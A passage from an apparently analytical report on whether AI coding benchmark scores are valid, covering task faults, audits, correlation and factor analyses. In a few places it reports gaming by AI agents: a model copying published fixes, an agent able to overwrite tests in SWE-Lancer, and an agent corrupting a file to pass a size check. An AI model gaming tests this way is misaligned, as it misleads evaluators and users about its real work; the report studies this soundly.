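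The model may also have known the answers. In February OpenAI found contamination rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix, but a model with internet access can look one up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of the benchmark, that a frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those successes remained once they blocked GitHub. The 114-task difference is 15.6 points, more than either minimum. However, they do not name the model, and many of the 114 tasks may have been sound.

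Some passes would also come from guessing. If an instruction has two natural readings and the tests accept only one, a model that picks at random passes half the time, and a model that follows the naming conventions of the surrounding code does better.

Finally, the audit could be wrong about some tasks. Audit error alone would explain the gap only if at least 28 percent of the agents' 200 verdicts or 42 percent of the engineers' 249 were wrong. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers checked major faults that an auditing agent had reported. They fully confirmed 73 percent of a sample of 56 across 12 benchmarks, and 92 percent of 25 from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI added human judgment to its agents' findings, so an error rate of 28 percent seems high for its audit, but a lower rate could still explain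 part of the gap.

These findings make the model's score hard to interpret. Its pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 73 percent, if it passed every broken task, to 100 percent by the agents' count, and from 70 to 100 percent by the engineers' count. The findings don't establish that the score was too high, because a solution that passes an overly strict test can be correct.

### Repairing the tasks

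Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, reviewed all 731 tasks. Auditing agents flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers judged every flag in the final round. When an engineer rewrote an instruction to resolve a flag, a second engineer who had not seen the original or its solution had to complete the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
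|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests too weak | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | None or unclear | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66 percent of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. OpenAI might not have counted these tasks as broken.

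On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent. Comparing this with the earlier 80.3 percent would mix the effect of the repairs with other differences, including the choice of tasks. Dan and colleagues made a smaller but more informative comparison, examining 27 repairs to instructions. In 18 of these cases, every agent they had tried on the old version had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

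On the old version, those 15 tasks produced false failures, which weaken a rule-out argument. The instructions left out a fact the agents needed, such as the requirement that a program strip ".app" from the end of an application's name.

The repairs may favor some models over others. One audit looked for faults in failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find faults that affected either of them than faults that affected only other models. Models may also still have memorized the projects' original fixes, which are older than the models.

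### A checklist and stronger tests

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had found similar faults in other agent benchmarks a year earlier. Their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, on coding and other subjects. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

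Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the error where they could. In a test of airline customer service, 38 percent of the requests are impossible to grant, and for those the grader checks only that the booking records stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs never varied in shape. OSWorld instead underestimated performance, because changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. This lowered the best open-source agent's score by 28 points.

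"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" reports errors of up to 100 percent, in relative terms, in estimates of agents' performance. This figure includes cases like SWE-Lancer, where an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100 percent without solving any task. Such cases show that a grader can be exploited, but they don't show how often agents actually do it.

Faults in tests can also change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. A later tool, SWE-ABS, writes some tests for code that the original tests never run and others to catch plausible but wrong repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS tests rejected about 20 percent of the repairs that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and that all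 30 entries changed rank.

Extra tests can also introduce new faults. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that SWE-ABS's developers inspected the tests they had added and found that 53 of 500 tasks had new tests that depended on incidental behavior of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. A ranking based on stronger tests is therefore an improvement only if the new tests check nothing beyond what the task requires.

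Removing doubtful tasks changes rankings less at the top than in the middle. When Wang and colleagues dropped the SWE-bench Verified tasks with major faults, the leading entries gained about five points and the top four kept their places. When they also dropped tasks with minor faults, some lower entries moved by as many as eight places. Part of the gain may come from removing difficult tasks, since leaving out tasks that models tend to fail raises scores whether or not those tasks are faulty.

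### Benchmarks written from scratch

Some developers have responded by writing new tasks instead of collecting old ones. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's writers created each task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. Agents work without internet access, and hand-written tests check what the software does, so agents can choose their own implementation.

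Datacurve compared the graders of its DeepSWE benchmark with those of SWE-Bench Pro by drawing 30 tasks at random from each and having a language model judge the agents' solutions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this result, but *SWEPatchTest* (2026) gives it some outside support. It used a language model to screen tasks for how strong, relevant and fair their tests were, and kept 110 of 113 tasks from DeepSWE and 461 of 731 from SWE-Bench Pro.

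*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the agents' solutions and found much worse results. For each passing solution, an agent listed the requirements in the task's instructions, looked for one that the solution violated, and wrote a test to demonstrate the violation. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behavior it tested. By this standard, 1,240 of 2,848 passing attempts on DeepSWE (43.5 percent) were wrong, which would lower the overall success rate from 45.7 to 25.8 percent. The share of passing attempts that were wrong was 29.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

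In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that a compressed snapshot was smaller than another but never opened it. An agent passed by cutting the end off a valid file to make it smaller, which corrupted it. A judge who rates the tests in advance could easily overlook this gap, and one who reads a long solution once might not notice that it corrupts the file.

The difference between benchmarks may also come from task length. Suppose an agent has a 3 percent chance of missing any given requirement, independently of the others. It would miss at least one requirement in 14 percent of tasks with five requirements and in 46 percent of tasks with twenty. DeepSWE tasks require large changes, so if a solution must meet every requirement to pass, many that are mostly right will fail, whether or not a project would accept them.

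Yao and colleagues examined only passes, so their corrections could only lower the scores. OpenAI's first audit had the opposite limitation, since it began with tasks that a model often failed. The results from Yao and colleagues also depend on how strictly one reads the instructions. In a simpler version of their audit, they applied a test written for one solution to all the others for the same task. Only about half of the solutions this test rejected had failed the full audit, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear instructions.

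For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and set the criteria for success. The benchmark combines automated tests with a language-model judge that scores criteria such as the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the change stays within scope. A solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. The tasks are not public, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from auditing them as Yao and colleagues audited DeepSWE.

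### Sound tasks and the construct

Better graders do not establish what the scores measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the nine coding benchmarks in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had an explicitly stated construct, which was software engineering capability in both cases. For six others, including FrontierCode, the researchers had to infer a construct from the kinds of task. They left out the ninth because its introductory post contained too little information.

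Seven of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues analyzed report a pass rate. Two of the seven, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas (which covers questions about code, test writing and restructuring), also report rubric-based scores. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, reports the share of tasks a user could complete in a web application the agent built. Berndt and colleagues stress that their findings do not make any benchmark invalid, and they did not check what validation the developers had done. But if a benchmark does not state its construct, readers cannot judge whether its tasks cover it.

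An audit cannot show what kinds of work a benchmark's developers left out, because auditors examine only the tasks it includes. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. That would still be true if all 500 task descriptions were complete, the tests accepted every correct repair and rejected every incorrect one, and no model had seen the answers.

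## How convergent and discriminant validity are tested

Researchers can test what a benchmark measures by correlating its scores with other scores. They should correlate strongly with measures of the same skill (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of other skills (discriminant validity). *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that a new test needs both kinds of evidence, because a high correlation may come from a shared testing method rather than a shared skill.

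Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a construct (in their terms, a trait) and a method of measuring it. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. Psychologists first noticed it in ratings. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike pointed out that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated 0.63, which was too high to be believable. A rater who admires a teacher tends to rate that teacher highly on everything. Overly strict hidden tests can have a similar effect in coding evaluations. If they reject correct work because its function names differ from the ones they expect, a model that guesses those names well will score higher both on fixing a library and on training a neural network.

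### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To separate construct from method, an investigator needs at least two of each and measures every construct by every method. The table of all the resulting correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for it:

1. Measures of the same construct by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. These correlations are higher than those between measures that share neither construct nor method.
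3. They are also higher than those between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods are used.

The first condition concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity. If the first fails, there are three possible explanations: neither method measures the construct, only one does, or the construct is not a single thing.

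Published tests often showed poor convergent and discriminant validity. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another. Scores from a word-association test of the same four traits correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with classmates' ratings of the same trait. The ratings mostly reflected classmates' general opinion of each child.

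A single correlation can mislead without the rest of the matrix. In another study, interview measures of attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses correlated 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude toward authority. But the interview measure of attitudes toward bosses correlated −0.10 with a checklist measure of those attitudes.

The methods should also be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between the two. If an evaluator runs two sets of bug reports in the same harness and grades both with hidden tests, the methods are very similar, so a high correlation between the scores is mostly evidence of reliability, not validity. Expert review is a more independent check, unless the reviewers see the test results before giving their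 verdicts.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives a set of models two kinds of work, software repair and machine-learning research. Hidden tests grade some attempts at each and experts review others, so every model has four scores. The correlations between them, all invented, are:

| | Repair, tests | Repair, review | Research, tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repair, review | 0.85 | | |
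| Research, tests | 0.90 | 0.80 | |
| Research, review | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The 0.85 correlation between the two repair scores is higher than the 0.80 between scores that share neither construct nor method. But the matrix fails the third condition, because a model's test score for repair correlates more strongly with its test score for research (0.90) than with the experts' score for its repairs (0.85). Sharing a method therefore relates the scores more closely than sharing a construct does. Someone who saw only the 0.85 would probably miss this and take it as strong evidence that the hidden tests measure repair skill. The fourth condition cannot be checked, because two constructs have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

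We can estimate the size of each influence by assuming that every score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the scores, one specific to the construct, one specific to the method, and a remainder. Scores that share neither construct nor method correlate 0.80, so the common part accounts for 80 percent of the variance. Sharing a construct raises the correlation by 0.05, so only 5 percent of the variance in a repair score is specific to repair. Sharing a method raises it by 0.10, so the method accounts for 10 percent, and the remainder accounts for the last 5 percent.

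What counts as contamination depends on the construct, so the method under one claim can be the construct under another. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore give construct and method equal status in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an update of the 1959 method. In the example, an evaluator could claim that the scores measure the ability to satisfy a particular kind of grader, and that repair and research are two ways of measuring it. The 0.90 correlations, which are the highest, would then be the evidence of convergence, so the data support this claim better than the intended one.

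Existing benchmarks rarely allow such a clean comparison, because nobody designed them to measure every construct with every method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had to group benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They note that a low correlation within a group may mean that a benchmark is invalid or that two benchmarks define the concept differently. Researchers also seldom have a validated benchmark to compare a new one with.

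### Release dates and general progress

In the example, most of the variance is common to all four scores. Progress over time is an obvious source of such variance among AI models, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. If two measures each correlate 0.9 with release date and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.81 with each other (0.9 × 0.9).

Partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third variable can predict. For two measures x and y and release date d, the formula is

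r(xy, without d) = (r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

If every measure correlates 0.9 with release date, the formula subtracts 0.81 from each correlation and divides the result by 0.19:

- same construct, different method: 0.85 becomes 0.21;
- different construct, same method: 0.90 becomes 0.47;
- both different: 0.80 becomes −0.05.

Little agreement remains between test scores and expert ratings of the same skill, while scores from the same kind of grader still agree moderately.

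Dividing by such a small number makes the result sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.9 with release date. At 0.85, the three partial correlations would be 0.46, 0.64 and 0.28. Their order can also change if some measures correlate more strongly with release date than others. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 for test scores and 0.80 for review scores. The partial correlation is then 0.48 between the two repair scores and −0.03 between the two test scores, so there is no longer any sign of method variance from the hidden tests. There is still a sign of it for review, where the two scores have a partial correlation of 0.72.

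Controlling for release date can also remove real differences in capability. If 2026 models are better than 2024 models at both repair and research, the formula subtracts that improvement. The partial correlation then shows only whether, among models released at about the same time, those that pass more tests also get higher ratings from the experts. This helps in choosing between current models or checking whether a benchmark distinguishes two skills, but it is less useful for judging how much a model can do. A benchmark could track the growth of a dangerous skill well over several years and still have a partial correlation near zero.

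However, some of the progress that the formula subtracts may not be real, for instance if newer models have seen more of the published solutions in training. Neither the raw nor the partial correlation shows how much of the progress is real.

Release date is also only a rough stand-in for general ability, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) controlled for size instead, which lowered the average correlation between 19 sets of questions from 0.64 to 0.48 across 4,395 openly available models. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, so improvement that comes from size still counts as part of the capability.

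Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons between concepts, but they suggest that later work could do so by subtracting the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In the invented example, this component is the average of the four scores, and subtracting it changes the correlations to −0.33, 0.11 and −0.78. The negative values are largely an artifact, because the four scores must sum to zero after the subtraction. In a symmetrical case like this, their correlations therefore average −0.33 whatever the scores measure. With 50 benchmarks, the correlations would average only −0.02.

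### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them, so two measures of the same thing may look different merely because they are noisy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the hidden tests have a reliability of 0.98 and the expert reviews 0.80, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two repair scores from 0.85 to 0.96, but the correlation between the two test scores only from 0.90 to 0.92. Sharing a construct then produces a higher correlation than sharing a method, at least for the hidden tests. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one measure can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another.

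But the same correction raises the correlation between the two review scores from 0.90 to 1.13, and no correlation can exceed 1. The formula is valid only if the errors in the two scores are independent. If one lenient expert reviewed both the repairs and the research, the leniency would raise both scores for the same models, and the formula would count this shared error as real agreement. The reliability estimate might also be too low.

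Correcting a correlation for attenuation is risky when scores are noisy, because small errors in the estimated reliabilities can change the result a lot. If two measures correlate at 0.50 and each has an estimated reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 1.00. If their true reliabilities are 0.60, it should be 0.83. The correction also widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it raises the correlation, so estimated reliabilities of 0.50 double the interval's width.

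An evaluator also has to decide which sources of error to include when estimating reliability. Repeated runs on the same tasks show how much a model's output varies, but not how much its score depends on the choice of tasks or reviewers. A reliability estimate based only on repeated runs may therefore be close to 1 and lead to almost no correction for measurement error, even if a different selection of tasks would have ranked the models differently.

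### Factor analysis and summary criteria

Factor analysis tries to explain a whole table of correlations at once by assuming that a few unobserved factors lie behind the scores. In its basic form,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores, f its values on the factors, and e the errors specific to each score. The loadings in L show how strongly each score depends on each factor. An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which factors can affect which scores, and checks how well the result fits.

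Dividing the invented scores into 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent was a small confirmatory model, and it worked only because it assumed that all four scores depended equally on each kind of influence. Without that assumption, a model with two constructs and two methods has 14 unknown values: eight loadings, four error variances, one correlation between the constructs, and one between the methods. The data supply only ten values (four variances and six correlations), too few to estimate all 14.

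Larger designs supply more data, but the model is still difficult to fit. Marsh and colleagues report that its fullest version, with correlated constructs and correlated methods, often fails to produce a solution or gives impossible ones such as negative error variances, even with data simulated to fit the model. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict how methods can affect scores, and experts disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues instead estimate error-corrected correlations from several indicators of each construct, then use significance tests to check those correlations against the original conditions.

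Researchers disagree about how low the correlation between two constructs should be for discriminant validity. Under the procedure in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), researchers check that scores for a capability are uncorrelated with scores for theoretically distinct ones. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) reject zero as a cutoff and require only that the correlation, after correction for error, be low enough for the measures to count as measuring distinct constructs. Their definition suits coding better because research involves writing software, so a research score uncorrelated with repair skill would be suspicious.

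Researchers often use one of two summary criteria to decide whether the correlation between two factors is low enough. The Fornell-Larcker criterion requires the average share of variance that each factor explains in its own indicators to be larger than the factors' squared correlation. It assumes that the factor model is correct.

Rönkkö and Cho consider the criterion severely biased because it compares a correlation corrected for error with a share of variance that has not been corrected. In one of their examples, two factors correlate at 0.75 and explain 52 percent of the variance in their indicators. They fail because 52 percent is less than 0.75², or 56 percent. In another, the factors correlate at 0.91 but pass because they explain 85 percent, which is more than 0.91², or 83 percent. The criterion therefore rejects the pair that is easier to tell apart.

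For two constructs, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between indicators of different constructs by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each construct. A ratio close to 1 means the constructs cannot be told apart, and researchers commonly use 0.85 or 0.90 as the limit. Rönkkö and Cho showed that the ratio is equivalent to a correlation corrected for unreliability, under the assumption that all indicators of a construct reflect it equally and have equal error variances. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) thought that indicators were unlikely to reflect a construct equally in most studies, and modified the ratio to relax that assumption.

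The invented example fails both criteria. Indicators of different constructs correlate 0.90 or 0.80, for an average of 0.85, and indicators of the same construct also correlate 0.85, so the ratio is 1. This is partly because some indicators of different constructs share a method. Leaving out their 0.90 correlations lowers the ratio to 0.94 (0.80 / 0.85). Despite its name, the ratio does not require more than one method, and a researcher who uses only one cannot tell from the ratio how much the method contributes to the correlations.

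Passing these tests would still be limited evidence. Campbell and Fiske noted that nobody can show that a measure differs from every other trait. For example, a repair score that differs from a research score might still be hard to distinguish from a measure of how well models follow instructions.

### Models as test-takers

Marsh and colleagues demonstrated their method on data from 18,047 students. An evaluator who wants to compare frontier models may have a dozen. To find an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation r between scores of n models, one converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both ends back. A partial correlation with one variable removed uses n − 4. For 12 models, the invented correlations have these intervals:

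| Scores share | Raw correlation | 95% interval | Without release date | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Construct only | 0.85 | 0.54 to 0.96 | 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.72 |
| Method only | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.47 | −0.18 to 0.84 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.94 | −0.05 | −0.63 to 0.57 |

The raw correlations show that the scores are related, but not whether construct or method matters more. With release date controlled for, 12 models are too few to show that any of the scores are related. The evaluator would need about 100 models for the difference between correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 to reach statistical significance, even with a test that accounts for the two correlations sharing the same models and one score. The personality study *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but even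 with its 25 models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 would run from 0.68 to 0.93.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but many belong to families that share training data, methods or an underlying model. If the 12 models were three nearly identical variants from each of four families, they would provide little more information than four models. With n = 4, the interval around 0.85 runs from −0.61 to above 0.99. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, allowed for this dependence by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and recalculating the correlations. This method works much less well with few families.

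The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in ability. Suppose repair scores from tests and experts correlate 0.85 across a set of models ranging from weak to strong. If an evaluator keeps only the models near the top, whose test scores spread a third as widely, the correlation falls to about 0.47, even though neither measure has changed. Adding old, weak models raises it. Campbell and Fiske considered range restriction more serious when it affects some traits more than others, as would happen if models were close to the maximum score in repair but not in research.

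Kearns questions whether AI models form a statistical population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and the set of models changes much faster than a human population does. A correlation among last year's models may therefore not hold for the next generation.

Training on many coding tasks with automated graders may teach models both to write better software and to satisfy such graders. If some models have had more of this training than others, scores on different benchmarks will rise together, and the correlation will not reveal which skill is responsible. If all the models have learned an exploit that raises every score by the same amount, the correlations will not change.

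## What correlations among benchmarks have shown

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects are quite different. Epoch AI compared how 15 or 17 benchmarks (its page gives both numbers) ranked the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

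Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.43 to 0.98. Epoch AI also warns that differences in release dates inflate the correlations. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

### The general factor

Researchers usually summarize such correlations with the first principal component. If every pair among p benchmarks has the same correlation r, this component's share of the variance is

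(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If every pair of 17 benchmarks correlates at r = 0.73, the first principal component explains 75 percent of the variance in their standardized scores. Many studies call a component of this size "general capability", but its size shows only that the scores rise and fall together.

The first studies mainly used tests that a model answers in a single response, and they found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor among 591 models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) built several components from standard benchmarks and used them to predict results on other tasks. One of those components mostly reflected programming.

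Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide the best evidence on agents. They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 54 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work). Each model ran in two harnesses, its developer's own and a common one called Terminus-2. In the common harness, the first component explained 73.7 percent of the variance.

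When they analyzed both harnesses together, that share fell to 67.1 percent. A second component explained 10.1 percent and completely separated runs in the developers' harnesses from runs in Terminus-2. No other component reached 6 percent. After general capability, the largest source of differences was therefore the harness rather than a separate coding skill. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a good fit between model and harness is useful information when choosing a complete system but a source of error when ranking models alone.

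Shi and colleagues ran every model on every benchmark, so they had no missing scores to fill in. But scores from eight models can vary in at most seven independent directions, so the analysis had little chance of finding many separate skills.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covered more models, using published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were missing for 77 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, and about four in five of the available scores came from the models' own developers. A two-factor method predicted hidden scores best, with a median error of 4.6 points. In the subsets with complete results, the first component explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance, though the subset with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models.

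Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with AIME and MATH-500, two tests of competition mathematics. Contest problems don't require searching a repository, so this correlation is evidence against interpreting a SWE-bench score as a measure of something specific to software.

A median error of 4.6 points is small compared with the differences across the whole range of models but large compared with the differences among the best ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the top thirty entries for SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighboring entries. The top two had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Safety decisions usually concern models near the top, where the correlations are least useful for telling which model is better.

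The size of the general factor also depends on how the scores are analyzed. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model to the scores of openly available models, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the factors jointly explained. After a logistic transformation of the same scores, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent, even when the factor analysis did not adjust for model size. Percentages from studies that transform scores differently, or fill in missing ones, are therefore not directly comparable.

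### The search for a coding factor

None of these studies found a factor that strongly affects scores on coding-agent benchmarks and has little effect on other scores. One would expect such a factor if agentic coding were a distinct skill. Some of the studies did find smaller patterns that might reflect particular skills.

The best-known analysis is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which examines the data behind its capability index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave similar weights to very different tests, such as the science questions in GPQA Diamond (0.30) and the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified (0.23). A second component was borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.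 Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This component might reflect skill at agentic work, Anthropic's training priorities or some other feature that Claude models share. It is very unlikely to represent skill at software repair, because SWE-bench Verified is not among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbors in the data, which may have made related models look more alike.

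Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a different second factor, with coding and long-document tests on one side and web search and competition mathematics on the other. Older Claude models again rank near the top, but the agentic search tests are now on the opposite side from them, as is CyberGym, a test of work on security flaws. The coding tests with the largest weights, BigCodeBench and MBPP+, involve writing short programs, not changing a repository. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research that relates this factor to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested.

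Individual benchmarks may also measure something that the general factor misses. Shi and colleagues hid half the scores in their table and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 6.3 points overall, 3.1 for BigCodeBench, 10.2 for CyberGym, and 22.1 for ResearchCodeBench, in which models write code for machine-learning research. The last two are the benchmarks closest to the cyber and research capabilities in safety frameworks.

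Chance could explain the result for CyberGym, since the analysis included only ten of its tasks. Chance is less likely to explain the result for ResearchCodeBench, where the models ranked in much the same order across its 191 tasks. That consistency might come from a separate research skill or from a peculiarity of the benchmark's grader or setup. The errors are also in raw points, so they tend to be larger on benchmarks where scores vary widely.

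Coding benchmarks sometimes rank models differently. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which compares ten models, Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth and sixth, respectively. *APTBench* (2025) reports that tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs predicted agent scores poorly. Range restriction is one likely reason, because models' scores on those general tests had converged, while their Terminal-Bench scores ranged from 15 to over 40.

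A strong factor within one field is also hard to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that one component explains 95 percent of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The analysis includes no tests from other fields, so this component could be general capability rather than cybersecurity skill. It may not even describe differences between models. The researchers standardized the columns of a 23-by-10 table. If the columns are the models, as that order suggests, the component mainly shows that the models did poorly on the same tasks.

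### What the label "software engineering" covers

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even though their tasks call for different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured the work directly. They took 2,487 tasks from two benchmarks of issue repair (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite) and three of feature implementation (FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench). They described each task's reference solution on three axes:

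- Spread is the share of the project's directories that the change reaches. A supplementary measure shows how evenly the edits are divided among files.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- Centrality combines the changed code's links to other modules, how often developers had recently modified the files, and the size and complexity of the functions involved.

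A solution that adds 90 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.9, whether the new lines contain an original algorithm or only comments.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes, and the two repair benchmarks differed on all three. Some of the differences come from how the developers built the benchmarks. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench both count as feature implementation, but FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench removes working code and asks the agent to restore it, so its solutions consist almost entirely of additions.

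These differences may be small. The statistical procedure could separate two benchmarks whose averages differed by only 0.2 standard deviations, and two normal distributions that far apart overlap by 92 percent. Also, the axes describe the reference solutions, so the finding does not show that the benchmarks measure different skills in the models.

Shayanfar and colleagues used 14,922 agent runs to study how these properties relate to success. Three Claude models and three Qwen models each attempted every task once, with a different harness for each family. For all six models, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality than failed runs did. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half the tasks came from FEA-Bench, and the analysis did not adjust for benchmark, so other differences between the benchmarks may partly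 explain the associations.

The runs also showed that a passing change can differ considerably from the reference. In its passing solutions, Claude Opus 4.6 typically changed more code than the reference on FeatBench and less on FeatureBench. Comments and documentation make up about a third of the FeatureBench reference lines, and an agent can often pass without restoring them. Incomplete tests could also help explain the smaller changes on FeatureBench.

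The same kinds of change were associated with failure in all six models, so these results are compatible with a single general factor. An interaction between model and kind of change would be evidence for separate skills, for example if one model did relatively well on widely spread changes and another on changes to central code.

A high score on "software engineering" is therefore weak evidence about kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out. Berndt and colleagues found two benchmarks with this stated construct, and even these test different work. DeepSWE tasks require large changes from short descriptions, while SWE-bench Multilingual tasks require fixes for reported issues in nine programming languages. Neither resembles much of what developers ask agents to do. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) draws on 4,782 sessions between software engineers and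 an agent. Many sessions moved between types of task from one message to the next, whereas benchmarks built from issues give one detailed request and grade one final change. The paper concludes that no coding benchmark is realistic for every use, and that benchmark developers should state the intended use and match the tasks to it.

An AI company could apply this advice to its research threshold by measuring the spread, novelty and centrality of the code changes its researchers make, then checking whether its coding benchmarks contain similar changes. A match would be evidence that the tasks are relevant, but only to the part of research that consists of changing code.

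### A discriminant test on agent-safety benchmarks

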